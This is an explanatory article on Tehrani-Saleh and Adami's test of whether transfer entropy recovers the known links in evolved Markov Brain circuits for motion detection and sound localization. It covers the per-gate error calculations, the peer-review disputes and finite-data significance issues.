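# Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's test of transfer entropy on evolved neural circuits

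## Transfer entropy and the evolved circuits used to test it

Transfer entropy is a statistic that neuroscientists use to estimate, from recordings alone, which neurons pass information to which. A recording shows when each neuron fired but not how the neurons are connected, so the estimate is usually hard to check. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), of Michigan State University, were able to check it. They produced small artificial circuits by simulated evolution, recorded their activity, and compared the links that transfer entropy indicated with the links that existed. Transfer entropy identified about three in four of the real links, along with a larger number that did not exist.

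Ali Tehrani-Saleh was then a doctoral student in computer science; Christoph Adami works in the university's microbiology and physics departments. Their test was prompted by *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015), a critique that used toy examples to show that transfer entropy gives wrong results when two sources act on a target jointly, as in exclusive-or (XOR) logic, where the target fires only if exactly one of the two sources did. Nobody knew how often such logic turns up in circuits that do something useful. The rarer it is, the more neuroscientists can trust the statistic.

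Between preprint and publication the authors changed the question in their title. The preprint of January 2019 asked *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Causality in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*; the published title has "Information Flow" in place of "Causality". The difference is roughly that between knowing and changing. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, explain it with a pair of questions. If I know the state of the source, how much does that help me predict the next state of the target? And if I change the state of the source, how much does the target change? Transfer entropy measures the help with prediction. To measure the effect of a change, one has to intervene in the system or already know its mechanism. (Confusingly, Lizier and Prokopenko use "information flow" for the causal quantity. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami use it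 for something closer to prediction: the sources in the immediate past that account for a neuron's uncertainty.)

The new title did not settle whether the paper was about causality. According to Entropy's *Peer-Review Record* (2020), which the journal published beside the paper, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami told a referee that they were "NOT using transfer entropy to infer causality" but following information through the neurons over time. The referee replied that the word "causal" still appeared about six times in the abstract. The final abstract replaces the draft's "causal influence" with "direct influence", but the test still judges transfer entropy against a table of which neurons' states affect which others', and these are causal relations. The paper is easiest to follow as a test of whether a predictive statistic can recover causal links that are one time step long.

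### Entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy

Entropy, in the plain words of Adami (2016), in *What is Information?*, quantifies "how much isn't known". For a variable that takes state *i* with probability *p(i)*, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A neuron that fires at random in a quarter of all time steps has 0.81 bits, since anyone who bets on silence will be right three times in four. A neuron that never fires has none.

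Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. It is defined as *I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)*, where *H(Y|X)* is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. It is symmetric in *X* and *Y*, so it cannot show the direction of influence. Comparing *X* now with *Y* one step later adds a direction in time, but the result can still be positive when neither variable influences the other. For example, if two unconnected neurons alternate between firing and silence in step with each other, the present state of either one perfectly predicts the next state of the other, and the delayed mutual information is 1 bit in both directions.

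The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, met this case in a chain of coupled equations that had settled into a cycle of two steps. The remedy he proposed in 2000 was to give the source credit only for what the target's own past does not already supply. With a history length of one, meaning that one past step of each neuron enters the calculation, the transfer entropy (TE) from *X* to *Y* is

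$$TE_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t, X_t)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the target's next state given its present state. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the source's present state is also known. For the two alternating neurons, both terms are zero, so the transfer entropy is zero too. Schreiber's definition allows longer histories, but Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used one step for both the source and the target.

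Transfer entropy is related to Granger causality, an older measure from econometrics that tests whether the past of one series improves a forecast of another, usually with linear regression. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the two measures agree up to a factor of two when all the variables follow Gaussian distributions, a condition that on-off neurons don't meet.

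In the simplest case, where one neuron copies another, transfer entropy correctly identifies the link, its direction and its size. Let *X* fire or stay silent at random with equal probability at each step, and let *Y* copy what *X* did one step before. The present state of *Y* doesn't help predict its next state, so *H(Y<sub>t+1</sub>|Y<sub>t</sub>)* is 1 bit. The present state of *X* determines the next state of *Y*, so the second term is 0 and the transfer entropy from *X* to *Y* is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from *Y* to *X* is 0, because the next state of *X* is random and doesn't depend on any earlier state.

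If *X* alternates regularly in this example and *Y* still copies it, the transfer entropy drops to 0 even though *X* still causes *Y*. *Y* now alternates too, so its own past predicts it perfectly and *X* adds nothing to the prediction. But forcing *X* into a different state would still change *Y* one step later. Lizier and Prokopenko found the same thing in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a fixed rule. In regions where the cells ran through a repeating cycle, they found that transfer entropy was close to 0 while their measure of causal effect stayed high.

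Transfer entropy can also make the opposite error, indicating influence where there is none, in a slightly larger circuit. Suppose a random neuron *W* passes its state directly to *X*, and to *Y* through a relay that adds one step of delay. The state of *X* then predicts the next state of *Y*, and the transfer entropy from *X* to *Y* is one full bit, even though no connection runs from *X* to *Y* and changing *X* would not affect *Y*. Schreiber found a stronger transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in a sleeping patient, but noted that both signals might be responding to a common trigger.

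### Markov Brains

The test circuits are Markov Brains, a kind of evolvable network. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes them in detail. Those in this test have 16 neurons, each either firing (1) or quiescent (0). The environment sets the sensor neurons, other neurons give the circuit's answer, and hidden neurons in between do the processing.

Logic gates connect the neurons. In this test, each gate reads two neurons at time *t* and writes to one neuron at time *t*+1. The gates are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. Four binary digits specify a gate by listing its outputs for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, in that order, so there are 16 possible gates. AND is 0001 and XOR is 0110. All the gates in a Brain act at once, and the network's next state depends only on its present state and what the sensors receive. The network can still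 have memory, because a gate can keep writing a neuron's state to that same neuron or to another.

When several gates write to the same neuron, it fires if at least one of them outputs a 1, which is the logical OR of the incoming signals. (Hintze and colleagues note that newer versions of the software add the signals instead.) Under the OR rule, a neuron can be wired to another without influencing it. If one gate copies neuron *A* to neuron *B* while another writes the negation of *A* to *B*, then *B* always fires, so *A* has no effect on it despite the two connections.

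A genome encodes the gates and their connections. In the earlier set of runs described in *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits* (Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami, 2018), the genome is a string of numbers between 0 and 255. The software reads it from beginning to end and builds a gate wherever it finds a 42 followed by a 213. The numbers after that marker determine which two neurons the gate reads, which one it writes to, and which of the 16 logic tables it uses. A mutation can therefore rewire a gate or change its logic, and a new marker creates a new gate.

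Evolved circuits are useful for testing transfer entropy because the right answer is available, which it seldom is for living neurons. *Role of connectivity anisotropies in the dynamics of cultured neuronal networks* (2025) describes inferring the connections between neurons from their activity as "still an open challenge", even though transfer entropy and a variant of it are widely used for this. *InfantConnect* (2026), which presents a software package for infants' brain-wave recordings, could check the accuracy of the package's transfer entropy tool only on synthetic data from a network of three nodes and one link. The real recording came with no known network, so the paper presents it only as a demonstration.

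Other researchers get around this by using simulated tissue. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026), for example, compares the known structure of simulated networks with the links that the same variant of transfer entropy recovers from their activity. Markov Brains have a further advantage for studying the question that the XOR critique left open. Their wiring and logic evolve through selection for a task, so the experimenter doesn't choose how many XOR gates they contain. A researcher can also remove any gate and rerun the Brain to see whether the gate mattered.

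The evolved circuits are still very different from real brains, and Tehrani-Saleh and Adami say their analysis is "not a substitute" for studying biological ones. Real neurons are noisy and do not all update at the same time. In the 2018 paper, each on-off neuron represents a group of biological neurons rather than a single cell. The genetic code also makes XOR gates no harder to produce than AND gates, which may not be true in living tissue. The number of XOR gates that evolve here is therefore weak evidence about how common such logic is in animals.

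The recordings are free of noise and cover every neuron, which favors transfer entropy and means that neither noise nor a missing neuron can explain an error. But the circuits are so simple that they meet few different inputs, which leaves little data for estimating the probabilities that transfer entropy depends on.

### The two tasks

The tasks are motion detection and sound localization, which neuroscientists have studied closely in animals. Both require a Brain to combine signals that arrive at different times, and each has a classic circuit model that uses delays.

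In motion detection, two sensory neurons represent neighboring receptors on a retina. An object moving from left to right reaches the left receptor first. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt's 1956 model delays the signal from one receptor and multiplies it by the signal from the other, so the product is high only when the two signals arrive together. A mirror-image unit detects motion in the opposite direction, and the circuit subtracts one unit's result from the other's.

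The Brain receives input from the two receptors at two consecutive time steps, which gives 16 possible patterns. Three count as motion in the preferred direction: 10→01, 11→01 and 10→11, where each pair of digits gives the states of the left and right receptors at one step. Their mirror images count as motion in the opposite direction, and the remaining ten count as stationary. A figure caption in the published paper lists 00→10 instead of 10→11, but this is almost certainly a slip, since it breaks the mirror symmetry and the referee's list has 10→11. The Brain updates once after the first input and twice after the second. Two output neurons then give its output. Both fire for the preferred direction, one fires for a stationary pattern, and neither fires for the opposite direction.

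The motion runs used a set-up similar to that of the 2018 study, in which a correct answer earned 10 points for motion in either direction and 3 points for a stationary pattern. Under those rewards, a Brain that gives the same answer to every pattern scores 30 out of 90 points, whichever answer it gives, so a Brain has to tell the patterns apart to score higher.

Sound localization relies on the small difference between when a sound reaches each ear. In L. A. Jeffress's 1948 model, the signal from each ear travels along a chain of delays, and a row of detectors lies between the two chains. A detector fires only if both signals reach it at the same moment, so the position of the detector that fires indicates the direction of the sound. In the evolved version, two sensory neurons receive sequences that last three time steps, with one ear's sequence ahead of the other's, behind it or level with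 it. Five such combinations represent five angles, and the Brain has one output neuron for each angle. It updates once after each time step.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 separate populations for each task, each for 10,000 generations. In such a run, as described in the 2018 study, a population holds 100 genomes, each of which starts as 5,000 random numbers with four gate markers inserted. In every generation, the software scores each Brain on all the patterns and gives the better scorers a higher chance of offspring. It then mutates the offspring's genomes, changing single numbers at a rate of 0.5%, deleting stretches of genome at a rate of 2%, and duplicating stretches at a rate of 5%.

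At the end of each run, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami took one of the highest-scoring genomes from the population. Of the 100 motion detectors, 98 classified every pattern correctly, as did 71 of the 100 sound localizers. They analyzed only these perfect circuits. The perfect motion detectors ranged from four to 17 gates, so a single circuit would not have represented the rest well.

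## Calculating the error for each kind of logic gate

The error from measuring information flow with transfer entropy depends partly on the logic of a circuit's gates. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated this error exactly for each of the 16 two-input gates before turning to the evolved circuits. In their setup, the next state of a target neuron *Z* depends on two source neurons, *X* and *Y*. Each source fires at random in half the time steps, independently of the other source and of its own past. The past of *Z* therefore doesn't help predict its next state, so the transfer entropy from a source to *Z* equals the mutual information between the source's current state and the next state of *Z*.

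### XOR, AND and the other gates

An XOR gate makes *Z* fire if exactly one of its two sources, *X* and *Y*, fired. Two of the four equally likely input pairs do this, so *Z* has an entropy of 1 bit. If *X* fired, *Z* will fire only if *Y* was silent, which has a probability of one half. The probability that *Z* fires is also one half if *X* was silent. Knowing *X* therefore leaves the uncertainty about *Z* at 1 bit, and the transfer entropy from *X* to *Z* is 1 − 1 = 0. By symmetry, the transfer entropy from *Y* to *Z* is also 0. Yet the two sources together determine *Z* completely, and changing either one alone always changes *Z*. James and colleagues used this example to show that transfer entropy can underestimate influence.

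The error is smaller for an AND gate. *Z* fires for only one of the four input pairs, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If *X* was silent, *Z* will be silent, and no uncertainty remains. If *X* fired, *Z* will do whatever *Y* did, which leaves 1 bit. The two cases are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the transfer entropy from *X* is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits. The transfer entropy from *Y* is also 0.31 bits. Together they account for 0.62 bits of *Z*'s entropy and miss the other 0.19 bits.

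The other gates behave like one of these two or have no error. The table lists outputs for the input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and all other values are in bits.

| Gates | Outputs | Entropy of *Z* | TE from *X* | TE from *Y* | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO, ONE | 0000, 1111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COPY *X*, NOT *X* | 0011, 1100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| COPY *Y*, NOT *Y* | 0101, 1010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
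| AND, NOR, two AND-NOT gates | 0001, 1000, 0010, 0100 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| OR, NAND, two OR-NOT gates | 0111, 1110, 1011, 1101 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| XOR, XNOR | 0110, 1001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The six gates without error depend on at most one input. The eight gates with an error of 0.19 bits each give the same output for three input pairs and the opposite output for the fourth. Swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs, the output, or both can turn any of these eight gates into any other. This doesn't change the entropies when the inputs are evenly distributed, so all eight have the same error.

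### When a neuron is one of its own inputs

In James and colleagues' other example, the next state of *Z* is the XOR of *Y* and *Z* itself, so *Z* changes state when *Y* fires and otherwise stays the same. Because *Y* is random, the present state of *Z* alone doesn't help to predict the next one, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the state of *Y* as well removes that uncertainty. The transfer entropy from *Y* to *Z* is therefore 1 bit, the whole entropy of *Z*, although *Z*'s next state depends just as much on its own present state.

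James and colleagues argue that this bit can't be assigned to either neuron. To show this, they repeat the calculation in the opposite order. They start with the past of *Y*, which gives 0 bits about the next state of *Z*. Adding the past of *Z* then gives 1 bit, so in this order the whole bit seems to come from *Z*. Neither order is more correct, and the information exists only in the two pasts combined. James and colleagues reserve the term "information flow" for information whose cause lies solely in the source's past. By that definition, no information flows from *Y* to *Z*, and transfer entropy overestimates the flow by 1 bit. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another.

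Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, had already analyzed the same toggle and judged it differently. They treated the bit as a real transfer whose effect depends on the target's state, and they faulted delayed mutual information for leaving it out. The disagreement is largely about what "flow" should mean. If the goal is only to detect whether *Y* acts on *Z*, transfer entropy gives the right answer for the toggle, because it is positive and the link exists. The error is worse for XOR with two separate sources, where transfer entropy is 0 even though both links are real.

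Williams and Beer also found signs of joint influence in real data. They reanalyzed the heart and breathing recording that Schreiber had used, and separated the transfer that depends on the target's state from the transfer that doesn't. The state-independent transfer was consistent with zero in both directions. This is only suggestive, because the separation relies on a redundancy measure that other researchers have criticized for comparing amounts of information without checking that the information is the same.

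Tehrani-Saleh and Adami repeated the feedback calculation for all 16 gates, again assuming that both inputs fire half the time. For AND, they got 0.5 bits from *Y* and 0.31 bits from *Z*'s own present state. These amounts add up to the full 0.81 bits, but Tehrani-Saleh and Adami count an error of 0.19 bits because the two inputs matter equally but get unequal shares.

However, an AND gate that feeds back on itself would not keep its states evenly distributed. Once *Z* is 0, *Y* AND *Z* is always 0, so *Z* never fires again and both its entropy and the transfer entropy fall to zero. The value of 0.5 bits therefore applies only to the first step from evenly distributed states. The other seven gates with an error of 0.19 bits don't preserve an even distribution either, because evenly distributed inputs make them fire in a quarter or three quarters of cases. XOR and XNOR do preserve it, so the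 toggle example is sound.

### The chain rule

The missing bits reappear if the second source's contribution is calculated with the first source already known. This is the conditional transfer entropy. From *X* to *Z* given *Y*, it is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Z*'s next state for an observer who already knows the present states of *Z* and *Y*. For a deterministic gate whose target has no useful past, the following chain rule holds:

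$$H(Z_{t+1}) = TE_{Y\to Z} + TE_{X\to Z\mid Y}$$

For XOR, the first term is 0. The second is 1 bit, because someone who knows *Y* needs only *X* to predict *Z*. The sum is 1 bit, as it should be. For AND, the first term is 0.31 bits. The second averages 0.5 bits, because *X* makes no difference if *Y* was silent and decides the outcome if *Y* fired. The sum is 0.81 bits. Swapping *X* and *Y* in the formula doesn't change the sum. If the target's own past is informative, or if the gate is noisy, the rule needs two more terms, one for the information from that past and one for the uncertainty that remains when all the inputs are known.

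Adding the conditional transfer entropies of both sources would overcount their influence. In the XOR example, each source has a conditional transfer entropy of 1 bit, so the sum is 2 bits, but the neuron has only 1 bit of entropy. James and colleagues conclude that the conditional measure, too, wrongly assigns a joint influence to single sources.

The gap between the pairwise and conditional values is the co-information, the information term shared by three variables:

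$$I(X_t : Y_t : Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) = TE_{Y\to Z} - TE_{Y\to Z\mid X}$$

The difference is 0 − 1 = −1 bit for XOR and 0.31 − 0.5 = −0.19 bits for AND. A negative value means that the two sources provide more information together than separately, and its size is the amount of information that the pairwise values leave out.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami use the term "encryption" for a co-information of −1 bit, because XOR is the operation used in the one-time pad, a cipher in which the sender combines each bit of a message with a random key bit. Someone who intercepts the result learns nothing about the message without the key. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) notes that the key alone also gives no information about the plain text. The partial hiding in AND, OR and similar gates is called obfuscation.

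This arithmetic was already known. Lizier and Prokopenko had described the chain rule in words, with each source's contribution conditioned on the sources already counted. Lizier, Flecker and Williams wrote it as an equation for two sources in *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013). The draft that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami submitted in December 2019 did not contain it. The journal's peer-review record shows that Reviewer 1 recommended rejection, partly because the draft presented it as a discovery that pairwise values don't add up to the target's entropy. The referee wrote that they "should not be expected to do so" and that neuroscientists already combined pairwise and conditional values for this reason.

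The revision added the chain rule, but Reviewer 1 was only partly satisfied, because the new text still criticized pairwise and conditional values separately without explaining that together they account for all the information. The published paper includes the equation and calls the simple sum "naive", but it still gives more space to how each kind of value fails on its own. Its conclusion suggests only that conditional measures "may be able to alleviate those errors".

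The referee was right about the mathematics. The gate table shows the error from using pairwise values alone, and it gives no evidence against conditional transfer entropy. How much the table matters to anyone who uses the pairwise form depends on how often the gates with large errors occur.

### The estimate for evolved circuits

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami counted the gates in their 98 perfect motion detectors and 71 perfect sound localizers. The motion detectors had 7.92 gates on average and the sound localizers 9.14. Some gates did nothing for the task, so they ran a knockout test, removing one gate at a time, along with all its connections, and scoring the Brain again. A gate was essential if the score dropped and redundant if the score stayed perfect.

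For each essential gate, they then used the table to add up the bits that pairwise transfer entropy would attribute correctly and the bits it would misattribute.

| Average | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Essential gates per Brain | 5.23 | 7.13 |
| Bits attributed correctly per Brain | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Bits misattributed per Brain | 1.33 | 2.39 |
| Bits misattributed per essential gate | 0.25 | 0.34 |

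The misattributed share is about 29% for motion detection and 38% for sound localization. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami conclude that the accuracy of transfer entropy depends on the task. Reviewer 3 thought the two tasks had produced surprisingly similar mixtures of gates, and asked whether there was a formal relationship between the mixture and the error.

If no essential gate has a constant output, the averages imply roughly 0.7 XOR or XNOR gates per motion detector and 1.6 per sound localizer, along with about three and four gates of the AND and OR type, respectively. The logic that James and colleagues warned about is therefore a minority of the gates in these circuits, but it isn't rare. On these figures, XOR and XNOR gates cause more than half of the estimated error in both tasks and most of the difference in error between them.

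Other evolved Markov Brains use XOR too. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, evolved Brains to repeat a stream of random bits after various delays. One Brain delayed a bit by XORing it with the next bit, then recovered it one step later by XORing the result with that same next bit. Bohm and colleagues call this roundabout method "not rare" in their results.

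The knockout test probably leaves out some gates that matter. If two gates can stand in for each other, removing either one leaves the score perfect, so the test marks both as redundant even though the Brain needs one of them. The evolved Brains probably contain such backups. In the 2018 study, Tehrani-Saleh and colleagues started some populations from a simple hand-written motion detector that already scored perfectly. Its descendants still gained gates, and most became less sensitive to losing one.

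Counting gates can also miss XOR logic that no single gate performs. For example, one AND-NOT gate may fire when only *X* fired, and another when only *Y* fired. If both write to the same neuron, it combines their signals by OR and so computes the XOR of *X* and *Y*. The estimate would include two errors of 0.19 bits, but the real error with random inputs is 1 bit.

Reviewer 1's main complaint about the estimate was that it applies the table's assumptions to circuits that violate them. The inputs to a gate inside a Brain are neither independent nor evenly distributed. The same neuron can feed several gates, some neurons form feedback loops, and an AND gate with random inputs fires only a quarter of the time, so the next gate receives an uneven input. If one input to an XOR gate fires in only a quarter of time steps and the other is random, the error drops from 1 bit to 0.81 bits. If the first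 input never fires, the gate copies the second and the error is zero.

These cases contradict the draft, which called the estimated error a "lower bound". In one passage, the preprint called the same figures an "upper bound". The error can also be larger than the table indicates. If the two inputs to an AND gate always fire together, each predicts the target perfectly, so the pairwise values add up to 2 bits for a target with 1 bit of entropy. The co-information is then +1 bit, and the error is 1 bit instead of 0.19.

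In the published paper, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami dropped the claim of a lower bound. They acknowledge that the inputs in an evolved network are not generally evenly distributed, and that the analysis "only approximates" the error and gives "a crude estimate". The figures of 1.33 and 2.39 bits are best read as a weighted count of the gates for which transfer entropy can give the wrong value. The actual errors depend on the states the neurons pass through while the Brain performs its task.

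## Scoring transfer entropy against a circuit's known wiring

The gate table assumes random inputs, which the gates in an evolved Brain don't receive. To test transfer entropy on a Brain's real activity, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami recorded the perfect motion detectors and sound localizers performing their tasks. They then calculated the transfer entropy between every pair of neurons and compared the results with the wiring.

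### Recording the Brains and mapping their links

Every trial began with all 16 neurons silent, and the Brain then updated three times. Recording every neuron's state at the start and after each update gave four snapshots per trial. This made 64 snapshots of each motion detector, from 16 motion patterns, and 20 of each sound localizer, from five sound angles. Each trial was recorded only once because the Brains are deterministic, so a repeat would give the same states.

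With a history length of one, the transfer entropy calculation uses pairs of consecutive snapshots. Each trial contains three such pairs, which gives 48 pairs for motion detection and 15 for sound localization.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami scored transfer entropy against an influence map, a table showing which neurons directly affect which. To build the map, they first listed the neurons that each gate reads and writes, leaving out gates whose output never changes. They then used a table of all 65,536 possible states of the Brain to work out what each neuron's next state depends on, and removed connections that have no effect on their target.

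At first, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami counted any transfer entropy above zero as a reported link. A reported link was a hit if it was in the map and a false alarm if it was not. A link in the map with zero transfer entropy was a miss.

The map is an approximate ground truth. It shows whether a link exists but not how strong it is, and it covers states that the Brain never enters during its task. For example, if one input to an AND gate stays silent in every trial, the output stays silent too. The map still lists both inputs as links, but neither can be detected from the recording.

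### Most of the reported links were false

The table gives the averages for each Brain. The misses and the last row are calculations from the paper's averages.

| Average per Brain | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Misses | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| False alarms | 19.0 | 45.1 |
| Hit rate | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of reported links that are real | 26% | 18% |

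Even a false-alarm rate of 7.7% produces many false links, because it applies to the pairs that have no link, which are nearly all of them. Dividing the hits by the hit rate gives about nine real links in a motion detector and 13 in a sound localizer, out of 256 ordered pairs. (The published rates fit this total only if it includes each neuron paired with itself.) A motion detector therefore has about 247 pairs without a link, of which 7.7%, or 19, are falsely reported as links. That is nearly three times the number of hits.

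Transfer entropy still did much better than guessing. A randomly chosen pair had a 4% chance of being a real link in a motion detector and a 5% chance in a sound localizer. A pair with positive transfer entropy was about seven times as likely as a random pair to be a real link in motion detection, and nearly four times as likely in sound localization.

These results depend heavily on the influence map, which seems to have changed during peer review. In the December 2019 draft, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami reported 13.1 hits and 15.2 false alarms for motion detection, and 21.5 and 34.4 for sound localization. The total number of reported links was almost the same as in the published paper, but about twice as many counted as real. The draft's rates imply about 19 real links per motion detector and 27 per sound localizer. That is more than the gates could provide, since each has only two inputs and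 the Brains averaged 7.92 and 9.14 gates.

Reviewer 1 thought the draft's example map was wrong, and asked how two neurons could influence a third in a completely separate part of the circuit and how anything could influence neuron 0, which is a sensor. The published link counts are within the limit that the gates set, so Tehrani-Saleh and Adami probably corrected the map. The correction made transfer entropy look worse than it had in the draft, where 46% of the reported links were real for motion detection and 38% for sound localization.

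Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also tried counting only links whose transfer entropy exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 1 bit. They plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold to produce a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Raising the threshold discards false links but also weak real ones. A threshold of zero gives the hit rates in the table. The links it misses have a transfer entropy of exactly zero, so a threshold could include them only by accepting every pair.

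*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* warns that ROC curves can make a method look better than it is when real links are rare. It recommends also reporting precision, the share of inferred links that are real. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami did not report precision, but they gave the counts needed to calculate it and explained why the false-alarm rates were so low.

### Where the errors come from

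Encryption and obfuscation, to which Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the misses, are probably only part of the explanation. With random inputs, only XOR and XNOR gates hide a real link completely, so links through AND-type or OR-type gates would still count as hits. Going by the gate counts, each motion detector has about 0.7 XOR or XNOR gates, which would hide about 1.4 links, fewer than the 2.5 misses. The remaining misses may involve neurons that never change during the task, or targets whose own past already predicts them.

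In sound localization, by contrast, transfer entropy missed fewer links than the gate counts predict. With about 1.6 XOR or XNOR gates per Brain, it should have missed 3.2 links, but it missed only 2.7 in total. The comparison is rough because the gate counts cover only essential gates, but it suggests that some XOR links had positive transfer entropy because their inputs were not independent and evenly distributed. The sound localizers had a higher hit rate than the motion detectors even though they use more XOR logic.

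False alarms have several possible causes. One is a common driver that affects two neurons after different delays. Another is what *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* calls the cascade effect. If *X* affects *Z* and *Z* affects *Y*, the transfer entropy from *X* to *Y* can be positive even without a direct link. James and colleagues also note this problem. Conditioning on *Z* can remove it.

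In a cascade, the signal takes two steps to get from *X* to *Y*. With a history length of one, the cascade therefore creates a false link only if the present state of *X* also gives information about its previous state. This is likely for the sensors in sound localization, which receive fixed sequences.

The recording procedure can also create false links, because every trial starts from silence. Suppose two neurons, *W* and *X*, are silent at the start of each trial and always fire after that, and a third neuron, *Y*, copies *W*. In each trial, *Y* is silent for two snapshots and then fires for two. The transfer entropy from *X* to *Y* is 0.67 bits, although *X* has no connection to *Y*, because the state of *X* shows whether the trial has just begun.

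Some of the false links ran backward, from a neuron to one of its sources. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami call these "causally impossible" and explain that they can arise when a signal is periodic. For example, suppose *X* repeats a cycle of two silent steps and two firing steps, and *Y* copies *X* one step later. The present state of *X* isn't enough to predict its next state. But the present state of *Y* is the previous state of *X*, and the present states of *X* and *Y* together predict the next state of *X* perfectly. The transfer entropy from *Y* to *X* is therefore 1 bit, the same as from *X* to *Y*.

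### The dispute over history length

Reviewer 1 proposed eliminating backward links by including two past steps of *X* in the calculation instead of one. The transfer entropy from *Y* to *X* would then fall to zero, because *Y* would add no information. The reviewer said that short histories are a well-known cause of such false links.

The December draft argued that a history of one step was "obviously" the best choice, since a Brain's next state depends only on its present state. Reviewer 1 replied that this is true of the whole network but not of a pair of neurons. A calculation for two neurons leaves out the other 14, and the pair's earlier states can provide some of the missing information. The reviewer cited cellular automata, where each new row also depends only on the row before it, but researchers had used histories of up to 16 steps.

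Other work on the method supports the referee. *JIDT* (2014), which presents a software toolkit for these calculations, states that the history must be long enough to capture all the relevant information in the target's past. *Efficient transfer entropy analysis of non-stationary neural time series* (2014) adds that the target's past can act like the key to a cipher, revealing a transfer that would otherwise stay hidden. A history that is too short can therefore cause misses as well as false alarms.

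In the second round of review, the referee complained that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami had not responded to this point and called their claim "demonstrably not correct". In the published paper, they no longer call a one-step history obviously optimal. They argue that a signal must pass from neuron to neuron, so a researcher can follow it one step at a time. They concede that longer histories could remove false alarms, but say these would cause more misses without more data. No more data can be collected from these Brains, because repeating the trials only repeats the same states.

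The trials provide little data for a longer history. With a history length of one, each calculation has to estimate the frequencies of eight combinations of the source's present state, the target's present state and the target's next state. With two steps of history for both neurons, there are 32 combinations and only two usable transitions in each trial. That gives 32 transitions in total for motion detection and ten for sound localization, so the sound localization data cannot include every combination.

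Longer histories can also hide real links, even with plenty of data. In the example of the four-step cycle, using two past steps would remove the false link from *Y* to *X*. It would also remove the real link from *X* to *Y*, because two past steps of *Y* predict its next state perfectly. The referee was right that one step is not generally the best choice for a pair. The published paper gives scores only for one step, so it is unknown whether two would have given a better score on these circuits.

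### Telling a weak link from chance

Counting every positive value as a link is a very permissive rule for short recordings. Transfer entropy is zero only if, for each present state of the target, the target fires next in exactly the same proportion of cases whether the source fired or was silent. Suppose the target is silent at the start of nine transitions and fires next in three of them, and the source fired at the start of four of the nine. Transfer entropy could be zero only if the target fired next in exactly one third of those four cases, which is impossible because four is not divisible by three.

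Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, shows how large this effect can be. In simulated series of 40 steps with three possible states, the standard measure leveled off at 20–25% of its maximum even after added noise had destroyed the relationship between the series. For unrelated random series, Kirkley derives an approximate average value of

$$\frac{C^{l}(C^{k}-1)(C-1)}{2N}$$

where *C* is the number of possible states, *k* and *l* are the history lengths of the source and target, and *N* is the number of transitions. The result is in natural units, which are 1.44 bits each. For on-off neurons and a history length of one, the formula gives about 0.03 bits for 48 transitions and 0.10 bits for 15.

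Kirkley's formula also casts doubt on Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's argument that longer histories reduce accidental correlations because there are more possible states. For a fixed number of transitions, the average it gives is six times as large with two steps of history for both neurons as with one. Longer histories can remove backward links, as the referee said, but they will tend to create more accidental links if every positive value counts.

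The usual solution is a significance test. Researchers shuffle the source series many times, recalculate the transfer entropy each time, and accept the link only if the original value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) shows that a formula can replace the shuffling in long series, where values for unlinked pairs follow a chi-squared distribution. For these recordings, the formula would put the usual 5% cutoff at roughly 0.09 bits for 48 transitions and 0.29 bits for 15. An AND gate with random inputs has a transfer entropy of 0.31 bits, just above the cutoff for 15 transitions, so a sound localizer's recording could barely distinguish the gate's transfer entropy from chance.

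Kirkley proposes a "reduced" transfer entropy that needs neither shuffling nor a chosen cutoff. It compares the lengths of two messages. In both, a sender transmits the target's next states to a receiver who already knows the target's past. If the receiver also knows the source's past, the states may take fewer bits to send, but the sender must describe a larger table of counts, showing how often each combination of past states led to each next state. Standard transfer entropy leaves out the bits needed to describe the table. The reduced measure includes them, and is negative if using the source's past adds more bits than it saves.

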